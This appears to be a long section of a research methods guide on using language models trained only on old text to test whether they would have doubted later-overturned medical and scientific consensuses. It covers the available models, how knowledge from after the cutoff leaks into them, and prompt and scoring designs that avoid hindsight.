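Not all of these models are usable. The StoriesLM models are encoders, which turn text into numbers for other programs to analyse, so they do not write answers. The maker of *GPT-1964* warns that it is "mostly useless" because it was trained too heavily on newspapers and can produce only newspaper prose. Kelly and colleagues could not find a copy of DatedGPT to test, so they relied on its published scores. That leaves talkie as the strongest candidate for early cases, ChronoGPT for 1999 to 2013, and PIT-4B for cases since 2014.

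Newer releases have mostly extended the idea to other languages. *Wieszcz-XIX* adds Polish models trained on pre-1918 text, and *Lüshi-1840* (2026) adds one for Classical Chinese. In April 2026, Levine and colleagues hoped to release a successor to talkie that summer, at about the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. At the end of May, talkie's Hugging Face page still listed only the 13-billion-parameter models, and the successor does not seem to have been released since. The team estimates that it could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough to train a model like the original ChatGPT.

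### Why the early models are weak

Nearly everything published before 1931 exists only on paper, so a machine has to transcribe it, and transcriptions of old scans contain many garbled words. In experiments by Levine and colleagues, models trained on conventional machine transcriptions learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70%. Transcription systems based on modern AI models make fewer mistakes but sometimes insert modern facts, so the team is building its own.

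To see how much training on old text hurts performance, the team trained a "modern twin" of talkie with the same design and amount of computation, but on web pages. The twin did better on average. About half of the gap disappeared when the team removed questions that would make no sense in 1930, and the two models were similar at basic language and arithmetic. The twin is the natural comparison for anyone who runs the consensus test on talkie, but its training text is cleaner and covers different subjects, as well as being more recent. *Time Machine Experiments* points out that no available model differs from a vintage model only in its cutoff.

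Some of the low scores are due to the language of the tests. *A Language Model from 1913* reports results on HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene. On the original version, talkie scored 49.8%, about the same as GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with an eighth as many parameters. Qwen3-4B, a small 2025 model, scored 65.9%. After the team removed modern topics and had another model rewrite the remaining scenes in older prose, Qwen3-4B dropped to 54.0% and talkie scored 52.3%. A tester should therefore write the case file in the language of the period, or talkie may look less capable than it is.

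On the harder ARC science questions, however, talkie got 35.6% right, well behind Qwen3-4B's 51.6%. Judging the evidence on ulcers is much harder than answering school science questions, so if talkie defends a bad consensus, it may simply have failed to understand the evidence.

The early models also retain little of their training text. *A Language Model from 1913* reports a test of them on historical events from before their cutoffs. The conversational version of talkie correctly explained and dated 34.5% of the events, and the best version of TypewriterLM 6.2%. The training text probably covers medical research less well than wars and elections. Almost 98% of TypewriterLM's training text is books from Harvard's library, and only 0.13% comes from its collection of scientific papers. The tester therefore can't assume that a model can recall a study just because it was published before the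 cutoff, and has to include the evidence in the question.

But the models have little room for evidence. TypewriterLM can take in about 8,000 tokens, PIT-4B 2,048 and ChronoGPT 1,792. For the last two, the evidence, question and answer must fit into about 1,500 words. Marshall and Warren's 1984 paper would have to be cut to a short summary, probably written by someone who knows how the debate ended.

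### The yearly series

The yearly series avoid the transcription problem because most of their text was digital from the start. Kelly and colleagues claim that a developer gives up "very little" performance by excluding later text. That is a fair description of the results on HellaSwag, where PIT-4B scored 72.2% and Google's Gemma-3-4B, an unrestricted model of the same size, scored 76.0%. But it understates the loss on other tasks. On the harder science questions, Gemma scored 54.9% and PIT-4B 35.1%, which is about talkie's level. The average gap over seven tests was 11 percentage points. More training text would probably narrow it, as Kelly and colleagues argue, but the consensus test depends on the kind of reasoning where the gap is widest.

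ChronoGPT is weaker than PIT-4B, averaging 48.9% on the same tests against PIT-4B's 58.1%. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025), which describes ChronoGPT's conversational version, says that the time limit reduces performance. It presents the models as a benchmark for measuring lookahead bias, not as competitors to the best models.

### Tuning without modern examples

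The usual examples for post-training come from people today or from modern models, and would bring modern knowledge and habits with them.

Levine and colleagues began by turning old books with a regular structure, such as etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias, into questions and answers. They then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rate talkie's replies and trained talkie towards the ones it rated higher. The average rating rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5, but after this stage an earlier version of talkie wrote in lists, like a modern web article.

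TypewriterLM's makers were stricter. They started from a passage in a source published before 1913 and accepted an answer only if its words came from that passage or from a short list of function words such as "the" and "this". Any number in the answer also had to be in the passage. A program discarded every answer that broke these rules. Claude Opus then wrote a question to fit each remaining answer, and people reviewed the results. The process produced 1,000 examples.

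To get more, the team trained the original 1913 model on those examples in reverse, to write a question for a given answer. It then wrote questions for many more period answers, and 287,860 pairs remained after a modern model filtered out the incoherent ones. The version of TypewriterLM tuned on this larger set followed instructions about as well as talkie on three of four measures. Modern models still had some influence through the filtering and the first questions, which Claude wrote, but every answer used to train TypewriterLM came from an old source.

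DatedGPT's examples came from each year's own training documents. Kelly and colleagues instead took modern sets of coding, mathematics and instruction exercises and removed those that mentioned later events. Filtering is easier, but the remaining exercises keep their modern style. Their tuned model still met only 31.3% of requirements on a test of simple instructions, such as staying within a length limit, so a tester who asks it for a probability and two reasons may not get them.

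Tuning a model on old reference books may also make it more inclined to repeat the consensus, because encyclopedias and manuals state what people believed and rarely explain why it might be wrong. It would be worth running each case on the untuned version as well.

### Which reversals a tester can use now

No public model that can write answers seems to have a cutoff between 1965 and 1998. This gap includes the cutoffs that matter most for ulcers and dietary fat. NoLBERT, a small encoder trained on text from 1976 to 1995, is a partial exception, but it cannot write answers and its training text ends after the ulcer reversal.

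Copyright explains much of it. Levine and colleagues stopped at the end of 1930 because the American public domain now ends there (Willison, 2026, gives the cutoff as 1 January 1931). That cutoff moves forward one year every January, so works from 1977 will be free to use in 2073, and different rules protect many later works for even longer. American works published before 1964 lost their protection early if nobody renewed it, which is probably why the newspaper series reach the early 1960s. Digital text is plentiful from the late 1990s onward.

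Computing costs are a much smaller obstacle. At the rates above, a model of DatedGPT's size with a 1982 cutoff would cost a few thousand dollars to train. The developer would need permission to use several decades of medical journals, and a large amount of ordinary text from the same years to teach the model to write. A library or publisher that already holds the rights could probably do it.

In the table below, the cutoff falls before the main evidence against each consensus.

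| Consensus | Main evidence against it | Cutoff | Suitable models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spiral nebulae lie inside the Milky Way | 1924 | 1913 | TypewriterLM, Ranke-4B |
| Continents do not move | 1950s–1960s | 1930 | talkie |
| Plenty of oxygen is safe for premature babies | 1951–1954 | 1946 | Ranke-4B |
| Ulcers come from constitution, habits and strain | 1983–1993 | 1950 | Ranke-4B (1946) is the closest |
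| The same | 1983–1993 | 1975 or 1982 | None found |
| Certain heart rhythm drugs save lives after a heart attack | 1989 | 1985 | None found |
| Cutting total fat to 30% of energy prevents heart disease | 2006 | 1984 | None found |
| The same | 2006 | 2003 | ChronoGPT |
| Hormone therapy protects healthy women's hearts | 2002 | 1999 | ChronoGPT |
| Tight control of blood sugar saves lives in intensive care | 2006–2009 | 2005 | ChronoGPT |
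| A strict early treatment protocol saves lives in sepsis | 2014–2015 | 2013 | PIT-4B, ChronoGPT |

Parts of the two famous cases can be tested. A Ranke-4B model with a 1946 cutoff could have been trained on the early evidence on stomach bacteria, so it can substitute for the 1950 model. The claim about total fat was still official American advice in 2003, three years before the results that contradicted it. But critics had publicly attacked the advice for years by then, so flagging the claim in 2003 would be less impressive than flagging it in 1984.

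Hormone therapy is probably the best of the recent cases, because the evidence was available at the time and could be misread. The training data of a 1999 model could already include HERS, a 1998 trial that found no protection in women who had heart disease. The claim in the case file should therefore be about healthy women, the group that the decisive 2002 trial studied.

The consensus for tight blood sugar control grew out of a 2001 trial in Leuven, Belgium, where it reduced deaths among intensive care patients, most of them recovering from surgery. In 2009 a much larger trial, NICE-SUGAR, found that 27.5% of patients died under tight control and 24.9% under looser control. A 2005 cutoff is safer than a 2008 one because a second Leuven trial had already given a disappointing result in 2006.

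The sepsis case is less certain. Three large trials found the protocol no better than ordinary care, but ordinary care had improved since the original trial in 2001. If that explains the result, the advice may have been right when experts gave it, and the selection rules would exclude the case.

A set of obscure cases would be more useful than any of these. The review by Prasad and colleagues supplies both reversals and controls, and ChronoGPT has versions with cutoffs before every trial in the review. For each practice, the tester would choose the version from a year or two before the trial, after checking that no earlier trial had already revealed the answer. The data and the cost would allow someone to run this test now. But ChronoGPT does only slightly better than guessing on hard school science questions, so a failure to separate the reversals from the controls would reveal very little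 about what a stronger model could do.

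## Checking whether later knowledge has leaked into the model

The cutoffs in the previous section are the ones the models' makers intended, but some later knowledge has leaked into the models. The best-documented example is talkie, whose training text should end with 1930. When Levine and colleagues asked it who was president of the United States in 1936 and what he had signed, talkie named Franklin Roosevelt, gave 1933 as his first year in office, and listed the National Recovery Act, the Agricultural Adjustment Act and the Emergency Banking Act. A well-informed American at the end of 1930 might have guessed Roosevelt, who had just won a second term as governor of New York, but nobody could have guessed the titles of the laws.

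According to the team, an earlier version with 7 billion parameters clearly contained information about Roosevelt's presidency. The released version also contains some details about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. The answer about Roosevelt gives 1935 as the date of two laws that Congress passed in 1933, so the model was probably trained on fragments of later text rather than whole histories. In the consensus test, even a fragment about the ulcer bacterium could change an answer.

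### How later knowledge gets in

Researchers have traced some leaks to wrong dates in library catalogues. TypewriterLM has a 1913 cutoff, but it could state that Czechoslovakia became a republic in November 1918. *A Language Model from 1913* traces this to *Mineral Resources of the United States*, a series that began in 1882. The catalogue may list a whole series under the year of its first volume, so the date filter let later volumes through. An earlier version of the model also described the Civil Rights Act of 1964, probably from a volume of the *Journal of the House of Representatives*, which began in 1789. The same error could affect medical journals. The *Lancet* began in 1823, so a filter based on starting years would admit every issue, including the 1983 letters that reported the ulcer bacterium.

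Old books can also contain modern additions. Levine and colleagues warn about editorial introductions and footnotes. TimeCapsuleLLM, which has an 1875 cutoff, produces the phrase "Digitized by Google", which comes from the scanning. That phrase is harmless, but a model could learn from the introduction to a 1960s reprint of Wegener's book that geologists were starting to accept his view.

AI transcription software sometimes inserts modern facts into its transcripts of old pages. These are harder to catch because the page is old and correctly dated, so someone has to compare a sample of the transcripts with the scanned pages.

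Later knowledge can also leak in through tuning. Levine and colleagues had a modern model rate talkie's answers and, in the last stage, trained talkie on its conversations with Claude Opus 4.6. In the recall test described below, the share of later events that talkie seemed to know rose from 0.3% to 0.9% after tuning, while the share of earlier events rose from 8.8% to 53.3%. This suggests that tuning made talkie better at expressing what it had already learned. A modern judge could still have a subtler influence if it has learned how old disputes ended and gives higher ratings to answers that doubt the losing side.

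The last route involves no later text. *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models* (Sarkar and Vafa, 2024) gives the hypothetical example of a model trained only on old news about companies that still exist. Small companies often close after a bad year, so the model would overestimate how well small companies do, even if every article were correctly dated. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives a real example. In 2002, Enron restated its earnings for 1998 to 2001, and many databases no longer hold the original figures. Broste's rediscovered thesis on the Minnesota diet trial is a similar case. Searching for modern words can't detect this kind of leakage, which Evans calls the shadow of the future.

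### Search tools that return later pages

A search engine's date filter can let through later information, whether the model is doing the searching or the tester is using the engine to compile the case file. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested these filters on 393 settled forecasting questions. They searched for pages from before each question opened and had a language model look for later information in the results. About a third of the 38,879 pages from Google contained some. For 71% of the questions, at least one Google page gave a strong hint, and for 41%, at least one revealed the answer. The figures for DuckDuckGo were 81% and 55%.

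Some of these pages had changed since their publication date. A database of missile tests first appeared in 2017, but its editors kept adding launches until 2023. An article from 2016 contained no later information, but a list of related articles on the same page mentioned a launch in December 2023. A page about NATO was marked as last updated in 2020 but mentioned that Finland joined in 2023. Omissions can also reveal an outcome, as when a timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran ran to 2025 and listed no war, which answered the question of whether there would be one by 2024.

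El Lahib and colleagues then had a model forecast 93 of the questions. They measured its accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome. Lower is better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25. The model scored 0.242 with clean pages and 0.108 with pages that contained strong hints or the answer. The search had found a page with the answer for each of these 93 questions, so the effect on a typical question would be smaller.

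Even with the bad pages removed, the order of the results may reflect later events. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with a limit of December 2018 and got prominent results about the city's virology institute, which became famous only with the pandemic. They can't prove that the pandemic caused this. *A Historical Corpus Is Not a Historical System* (2026) provides firmer evidence from an experiment that kept the documents fixed and changed only what the search system had stored from past use. When the system could draw on later use, it found 2.62 to 5.24 percentage points more of the relevant items. A search today for old papers on stomach bacteria will probably put Freedberg and Barron's near the top, although a doctor in 1950 might never have come across it.

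A safer method is to search a frozen archive. In *Hindcast*, Ye, Dineen and colleagues (2026) stored about 18.3 million Reddit posts and comments from January 2024 to January 2026, each with its exact time of writing. Every search has a cutoff, and the database withholds anything written later, so the restriction doesn't depend on the model following instructions. They tested nine models on 216 questions from a prediction market, where people bet on events. Searching the archive improved the Brier scores of eight of the nine, which suggests that the gains from searching reported in earlier work were not entirely due to leakage. But the results may overstate how much the archive helps, because the team used the known outcomes when it selected questions that the posts covered well.

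Freezing the archive does not remove later knowledge that the model gained in training. Ye and colleagues addressed this by using only models older than the questions. For the same reason, *FutureSim* (2026), which also replays past news from a stored archive, used search software with a component trained before the events in question. For the consensus test, a dated set of medical journals and a simple word search would probably be enough.

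### Surprisingness and recall

To check the model itself, a tester can start by measuring how improbable it finds descriptions of events before and after the cutoff. *A Language Model from 1913* gives the formula:

surprisingness in bits per byte = L / (B × ln 2)

Here L is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the text, and B is the length of the text in bytes (roughly, characters). Dividing by ln 2, about 0.693, converts L to bits. If L is 50 for a description of 60 characters, the surprisingness is 50 / (60 × 0.693), or about 1.2 bits per byte.

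In a clean model, the score should be fairly level for events well before the cutoff, rise around it and then stay higher. Some rise just before the cutoff is normal, because by then people had written little about the latest events. The TypewriterLM team found this pattern in the vintage models it tested, while the score for Llama-3.1-8B, a modern model, stayed roughly flat across the same decades. But talkie also shows the expected rise despite its known leaks, so an average over hundreds of events can show only that most later text is missing.

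In the recall test, each vintage model was given events one at a time and had to say what each event was and when it happened. The team collected 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025 from Wikipedia's timelines, removed 196 whose descriptions mentioned a year, and then kept the 1,744 that Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, a modern model, could explain and date correctly. Gemini marked the vintage models' answers in two ways. The strict mark required the right year and a correct detail that was not in the question, while the lenient mark required only the detail.

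| Model | Surprisingness before / after cutoff | Earlier events recalled (strict / lenient) | Later events recalled (strict / lenient) |
|---|---|---|---|
| talkie, tuned | 1.320 / 1.870 | 34.5% / 53.3% | 0.0% / 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM, tuned on the larger set | 1.227 / 1.616 | 6.2% / 20.3% | 0.1% / 0.6% |
| GPT-1900, tuned | 1.541 / 2.186 | 5.6% / 13.5% | 0.0% / 0.2% |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1.650 / 1.960 | 0.0% / 0.5% | 0.0% / 0.0% |

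The low figures in the last column are reassuring only if the model can recall events at all. TimeCapsuleLLM showed no knowledge of later events, but it showed almost none of earlier ones either. The result for talkie means more, because it recalled many earlier events and would presumably have recalled many later ones if its training text had covered them. Even so, 0.9% of 1,025 later events is about nine events, and the strict mark detected no leaks in a model whose makers say it has knowledge of the United Nations.

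The only strict leak in TypewriterLM concerned the founding of the International Labour Organization in 1919, and the team has not yet found its source. The test also covers only events famous enough to be part of Gemini's knowledge, which excludes most medical trials.

### Tests from economics

Economists who use language models for forecasting have developed tests that can show leakage more directly. Sarkar and Vafa write an outcome as Y = μ + ε, where μ is the best prediction that the information available at the time allows and ε is the part nobody could have predicted. A forecaster with only that information can match ε only by luck, so a model whose predictions correlate with ε beyond chance must have later information.

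They applied this to Llama 2, whose training data extends well past 2019. They gave it 1,000 earnings calls, in which companies discuss their results, from September to November 2019, and asked what risks each company faced in 2020. "COVID-19" appeared in 6.8% of the answers when they told the model not to use later information, and in 12.2% when they didn't. They also asked the model to pick the winners of elections to the US House of Representatives. It was right 70–80% of the time even in races with margins of 0.5% to 2%, which are very hard to predict.

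A tester could adapt this to the 1999 version of ChronoGPT by asking about 50 very close House races from 2000. A model that was guessing would get about 25 right, and would get 35 or more only about three times in a thousand. The candidate descriptions would have to date from before the vote, because a biography written later may reveal the winner. The tester should also ask about close races before 1999, to see whether the model can recall election results at all.

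Asking for exact numbers is another good test, since a model can't work them out by reasoning. In *The Memorization Problem*, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) asked GPT-4o for past economic figures. Its answers for the US unemployment rate were off by an average of 0.03 percentage points before its October 2023 cutoff and 0.26 points after it. When they told it to ignore everything after 2010, its answers on whether economic growth was above 2.5% were still 98.0% accurate for the years after 2010, but only 40% accurate after its real cutoff. For a medical case, the tester could ask for the number of patients or deaths in a trial that had not reported by the model's date limit.

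Later knowledge can leak into a model's answers without taking the form of a fact the model can state. In *Total Recall?*, Crane, Karra and Soto (2025) asked Claude Sonnet 3.5 for past growth figures, which statisticians publish and later revise. Whether they asked for the first figure or the revised one, the model gave a mixture of the two. A modern model's impression of how strong the case for hormone therapy looked in 1999 could similarly mix opinions from before and after the 2002 trial.

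Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, tested whether memory was improving a language model's forecasts. They gave Llama-3.3-70B only a company's name, its stock symbol and a date, and asked whether the share price rose or fell that day, with "unknown" as a third option. They used the combined probability of "up" and "down" to measure how much the model seemed to remember. For Kodak on 29 July 2020, when news of a government loan pushed the shares up sharply, the model gave "up" a probability of 99.99% without seeing any news.

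The average memory score fell to almost zero just after the model's training data ended. Before that date, the model's forecasts from headlines predicted returns better where the score was higher, which suggests that memory was helping. This link disappeared after the date. The same comparison would work for the consensus test. The tester would ask the model whether each claim later proved wrong, without showing it the evidence, and then check whether the model's correct flags come mainly from the cases it seems to remember.

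*Fake Date Tests* (Eliseev and Seleznev, 2026) describes tests for modern models that are instructed to ignore later events. In one example, the prompt gives the date as May 2005, the US interest rate as 3.0%, and figures for growth and inflation. The model has to forecast next year's rate without using anything it knows from after May 2002. A second version gives the same figures but changes the date to February 2030. If the model follows the instruction, its forecasts should be the same under both dates. Eliseev and Seleznev collected 100 forecasts with each version, for 80 dates and three economic variables. Kimi-K2, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.1 all failed because their forecasts differed between the two versions for at least part of the period.

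Eliseev and Seleznev's second test moves the information limit up to the forecast date, to see whether the model relies on background knowledge about that time. It makes sense only for a model that passes the first test, which they acknowledge is not conclusive. A model might react to the year 2030 for an unrelated reason, such as its frequent appearance in science fiction, or it might pass because it uses later knowledge in both versions. For the consensus test, it would be worth giving a modern model the same ulcer evidence under two different dates, but the result should count only as a warning sign.

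### Stated and effective cutoffs

A model's knowledge may also stop well before its stated cutoff. Ai2's *Tracing knowledge cutoffs* (2025) describes a study in which researchers gave models successive dated versions of the same documents and measured how well the models predicted each version. In many cases, the version a model predicted best was older than its stated cutoff implied. This can happen because recent collections of web text contain many outdated pages, and software that removes near-duplicates may keep the old version. The researchers could confirm these causes for Olmo, whose training text is public, but not for closed models.

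An early effective cutoff could look like poor judgment in the consensus test. The 1999 version of ChronoGPT may have learned its medicine mostly from text written before HERS, the 1998 trial of hormone therapy. If it defends the therapy, it may lack information about the trial. A tester could check for an early effective cutoff by measuring how well the model predicts the text of successive editions of a medical textbook.

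It is harder to establish that a model knows about events after its stated cutoff. Paleka and colleagues found that GPT-4o, whose stated cutoff is October 2023, could give the date of Joe Biden and Xi Jinping's mid-November meeting once they told it that its cutoff was November. They could not confirm a leak, because newspapers were already discussing the visit in October and the model may have guessed the date. Lopez-Lira and colleagues found no sign that the same model recalled data from after its cutoff, but they had only 17 months of such data to check.

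The company that runs a model can also add later facts through hidden instructions. Claude's hidden instructions reportedly mentioned Donald Trump's January 2025 inauguration, although the model's stated cutoff was November 2024. A model's training can't have included anything that appeared after its release, so the safest cases for testing a modern model are those in which the decisive evidence appeared after that date.

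### Probing for the later theory

A model can pass all these tests and still know how the ulcer case ended. Lopez-Lira and colleagues explain why no test can rule this out. A correct answer proves that the knowledge is there, but a wrong one doesn't prove that it is absent, because a different question might bring it out. Passing shows only that the tester did not find the leaks they looked for, so it makes sense to look for the ones that would matter most. Before asking about a consensus, the tester can probe for the theory that replaced it:

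1. List the words, people and results that became known only after the cutoff. For ulcers in 1982, the list would include *Helicobacter* and the work of Marshall and Warren. For continental drift in 1930, it would include plate tectonics, sea-floor spreading and the geologist Harry Hess. Make a list for each control case too, because leaked knowledge can also save a model from a false alarm.
2. Check when each item first appeared in print. The Women's Health Initiative began in the 1990s, so a clean 1999 model may know the trial's name, but it can't know the result.
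3. Search the training text for these items if it is available. Allow for transcription errors.
4. Ask the model about each item in several ways, and ask the untuned version as well. Mix in some invented terms, because a model may guess what "sea-floor spreading" means from the words alone.
5. Compare the model's surprise at true and false versions of a later result. For tight blood sugar control, this could be the pair of death rates in the NICE-SUGAR trial. A clean model should not find the true pair more probable than other plausible pairs.
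6. Ask the real question in a new conversation, so that the model does not see the terms from the probes.

The tester should decide in advance what counts as a leak. A model could get one trial figure right by luck, but if it gets several right, or accurately describes a discovery it could not have guessed, the tester should exclude that case for that model. The tester must make this decision before the model answers the real question, and should report how many reversals and how many controls were excluded this way.

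To measure how small a leak the probes can detect, the tester could also train copies of the vintage model on different numbers of pages about the later theory, then run both the probes and the real question on each copy. If training on ten pages is enough to change a model's answer about ulcers but the probes detect nothing until it has been trained on fifty, the probes are too weak to rely on.

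## Asking the question and scoring the answer

A model can pass every leakage check and still learn the outcome from the tester. Testers usually know how each famous case ended, and this can affect the question, the choice of evidence and the scoring. This hindsight contamination is hard for testers to notice in their own work because of hindsight bias. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) describes this bias as the tendency to find an outcome more predictable after learning that it happened.

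### Two bad prompts and a better one

Suppose a tester has a vintage model with a cutoff at the end of 1982 and asks it this:

> Doctors blame stomach ulcers on constitution and stress. Several researchers have seen spiral bacteria in the stomach. Could doctors be overlooking an infection?

The prompt names the answer, so a model needs no judgment to agree with it.

A question can hint at the answer even without the word "bacteria". Another tester might ask neutrally whether the consensus is sound, but attach only these facts: ulcers return when patients stop taking cimetidine, fewer return after bismuth, a St. Louis doctor had good results with bismuth in the 1930s, and an antibiotic stops the stomach from producing ammonia. All four facts were in print by 1982, but nobody then would have picked them out, and the tester has omitted the family studies, the link with blood group O and Palmer's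 negative result. Given only those four facts, even a model that weighs evidence badly would probably question the consensus.

The choice of question can also hint at the answer. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A forecaster who knows the test takes place in 2025 can rule out "yes", because she would not have turned 100 until 2026. Similarly, a model that recognises a test about old medical beliefs might guess that people mostly ask about the ones that were overturned. Mixing the reversals with controls makes that guess useless.

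Questions written after the event also tend to be too specific. Paleka and colleagues examined a set of forecasting questions generated from news reports. One asked whether a body would turn up in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit. They estimate that over 90% of the set was similarly over-specific, and even weak classifiers, simple programs that sort questions into "yes" and "no", got more than 80% right. In the consensus test, a claim that tight blood sugar control reduces deaths "within 90 days" would be suspicious, because the trial that overturned the practice measured deaths at 90 days.

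A better prompt uses the same words for every claim:

> Medical authorities in 1982 accept the following statement: [claim]. Below are extracts from ten papers on the subject. What is the chance, from 0 to 100%, that medical authorities will still accept the statement in 2002?

The tester asks this question about dozens of claims from the same textbooks and guidelines, each in a new conversation. One, which gets no special treatment, is that people get ulcers because of constitution, habits and strain. Another is that reducing acid heals ulcers, and a third might be that gluten damages the intestine in coeliac disease.

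Stating the date and the type of source is worthwhile even for a vintage model, because its training text may span a century. In *Chronologic*, a test of how well models represent the years 1831 to 1930, Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 questions with the wrong descriptions of their historical setting, and its scores fell by 6 to 14 points.

### Choosing the evidence by a rule

The ten papers should come from a fixed search that follows the same rule for every claim. For example, the tester could search an index of medical papers for the name of the disease and the word "cause" or "treatment", keep papers from the ten years before the cutoff, and draw ten at random. If the tester needs to rank the results, Paleka and colleagues suggest a simple method such as TF-IDF, which isn't trained on information about later events. TF-IDF scores a document by how often it uses the search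 words and how rare those words are in other documents.

A fair rule for selecting papers will often miss the evidence that now seems decisive. If ten papers are drawn at random from the 162 that Radomski and colleagues analysed, there is only about a 23% chance that they include any of the four that mentioned bacteria as a possible cause. This realistically reflects what a doctor would have read in 1950, so the test at that date is whether the model notices that the evidence for the personality theory is weak. Because a single draw may be unrepresentative, the tester should draw several packets for each claim and average the answers.

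The extracts should be in the original authors' words, such as the abstract or the closing summary, cut to about 100 words by a fixed rule. Ten extracts of this length fit even in the yearly models' small context windows. Having a modern model write summaries instead is risky because its training data reveals which findings turned out to matter. *HindsightBench* (2026), which presents a method for detecting hindsight in models that reason about dated decisions, cites earlier work in which the advantage from hindsight remained after names were removed. Its audit costs $19–30 for a mid-priced commercial model, so anyone who uses a modern model to prepare cases can afford to check it first.

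### Keeping the outcome from the people involved

The safest person to write a case is someone who doesn't know whether the consensus was later overturned. For an obscure claim about anaesthesia, this could be a doctor from another specialty, who would copy the claim from the two documents that establish the consensus. For ulcers, it is hard to find anyone suitable who doesn't already know the outcome.

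*Predicting the Past* (Gill, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2025) proposes tournaments in which historians predict the contents of recently released archive documents that they have not seen. The organisers, who have seen the documents, provide the background information, so it could reveal the answer, just as a case file could.

The wording of a claim can give away whether it was later overturned. In Tayebi Arasteh's study of clinical claims, most of the signal came from the claims' wording. To check for this, the tester can show the claims, without any evidence, to people who do not know the outcomes and ask them to guess which ones were overturned. The tester could also train a simple classifier on the wording of some claims and test it on the rest. If either the people or the classifier does much better than chance, the wording may be giving away the answer, or it may carry legitimate information,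 since authors often hedge weak claims. The tester should therefore look at which words are responsible before rewriting anything.

Before running the model on any scored case, the tester should publish the prompt, the search rule, the number of answers per claim, the threshold for a flag and the scoring method. Gill and colleagues recommend this kind of registration to historians, and suggest that scholars who disagree settle the terms of a test together beforehand. For dietary fat, a critic and a defender of the official advice could agree on the labels. Registration stops the tester from changing the rules after seeing the answers, but it doesn't remove hindsight already in the prompt. Testers who want to compare prompt wordings should use practice cases and exclude them from the score.

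The tester should also check whether irrelevant changes affect the answers, as Eliseev and Seleznev did with fake dates. The tester could reverse the order of the papers, or ask for the chance that authorities will abandon the claim instead of keep it. If a model gives a 70% chance that they will keep it and a 60% chance that they will abandon it, the two add up to more than 100%, and the tester shouldn't put much weight on either.

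Written reasons need marking, unlike numerical answers, and markers who know the outcome may prefer reasons that point to it. Having people or models compare answers in unlabelled pairs helps. Underwood and colleagues used a Claude model to judge pairs, and used pass-or-fail marking only for question types where the model's rate of each kind of error was below 5%. They preferred pairs because readers in their earlier work could tell real historical passages from imitations when they saw them side by side, but not always when they saw one alone.

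A marker who remembers how the ulcer dispute ended can still favour the winning side after the labels are removed. To measure this bias, the tester can write pairs of equally careful answers, one doubting the consensus and one defending it, and check whether the marker tends to prefer the answer that turned out to be right.

### Four ways of asking for a judgment

Asking the model for the probability that a claim will still be accepted in twenty years tests its forecasting. This answer is the most useful to the ministry and the easiest to score, but the result depends heavily on the period chosen. The ulcer consensus still stood in 1970, twenty years after the 1950 cutoff, so a model that gave it a high chance of lasting would be right about the experts even though the theory was wrong. With a 1975 cutoff, the same question would run to 1995, just after the NIH conference. The tester should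 use the same period for every claim and score the answer by what experts believed at the end of it.

A **grade for the evidence** measures whether the model notices how well supported a claim is. The scale could run from A, for several large randomised trials with consistent results, to D, for expert opinion alone. People who have read the same packet and don't know the outcome should set the correct grade. It shouldn't depend on whether the consensus later fell, since a badly supported claim can be true. Tayebi Arasteh found that the grades modern models stated were no better than chance, so a small vintage model will probably do badly.

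**Ranking many claims by doubtfulness** is a way around a model's general tendency to agree or object. A model that doubts everything still has to put some claims below others. Forty claims with their evidence will not fit into a small model's window, so the tester shows two at a time and asks which is more doubtful. The Bradley–Terry method, which resembles chess ratings, turns the answers into a ranking. It gives each claim a doubt score d so that

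chance that the model picks A over B = d(A) / (d(A) + d(B))

A claim with a score of 3 would beat a claim with a score of 1 in 75% of comparisons. Forty claims make 780 pairs, and the tester should ask about each pair in both orders in case the model favours whichever claim comes first. The result is the share of reversal–control pairs in which the reversal ranks as more doubtful. Guessing would give 50% on average.

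Only the order this method produces is reliable. Underwood and colleagues, who used it to score imitations of historical writing, warn that when one group of answers always beats another, the size of the gap between them is largely arbitrary. The ministry also can't learn from a ranking how likely the most doubtful claim is to be overturned.

Comparing the **relative probability of two opposed sentences** requires no answer from the model. The tester supplies the evidence, adds a sentence such as "The treatment lowers the death rate", and measures the probability the model assigns to it. The tester then repeats this with "The treatment does not lower the death rate". Only the added sentence is scored. The surprisingness test in *A Language Model from 1913* likewise used introductory words as context without scoring them.

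### What suits a small vintage model

*Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (Hu and Frank, 2024) compares harder and easier ways of testing the same ability. In one puzzle, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The coat costs $1.50, but the tempting answer is $3. In the harder version, the model had to write its answer. The easier version tested whether the model assigned a higher probability to the correct answer than to the tempting one. Across several tasks, the harder version lowered scores most for models with fewer parameters or less training.

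*Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) also distinguishes reading a model's probabilities from asking it about a sentence. *Lüshi-1840* notes that a model's answer to a prompt depends on both its knowledge and how well it follows instructions.

In *Chronologic*, the untuned version of talkie got 44.0% of knowledge and reasoning questions right when Underwood and colleagues compared the probabilities it gave to ready-made answers, but only 20.3% when it wrote its own. Part of this gap is luck, because a model can guess correctly among a few options.

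The best evidence for using opposed sentences comes from neuroscience. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) paired 200 abstracts published in 2023 with versions whose results had been changed but were still plausible. Whichever version was less surprising to a model counted as its choice. The models chose correctly 81.4% of the time on average, compared with 63.4% for 171 neuroscientists. Untuned models did better than their conversational versions, and models were more often right when the difference in surprise was larger. They did much worse when given only the sentences that differed, without the background and methods, so the evidence packet is probably essential.

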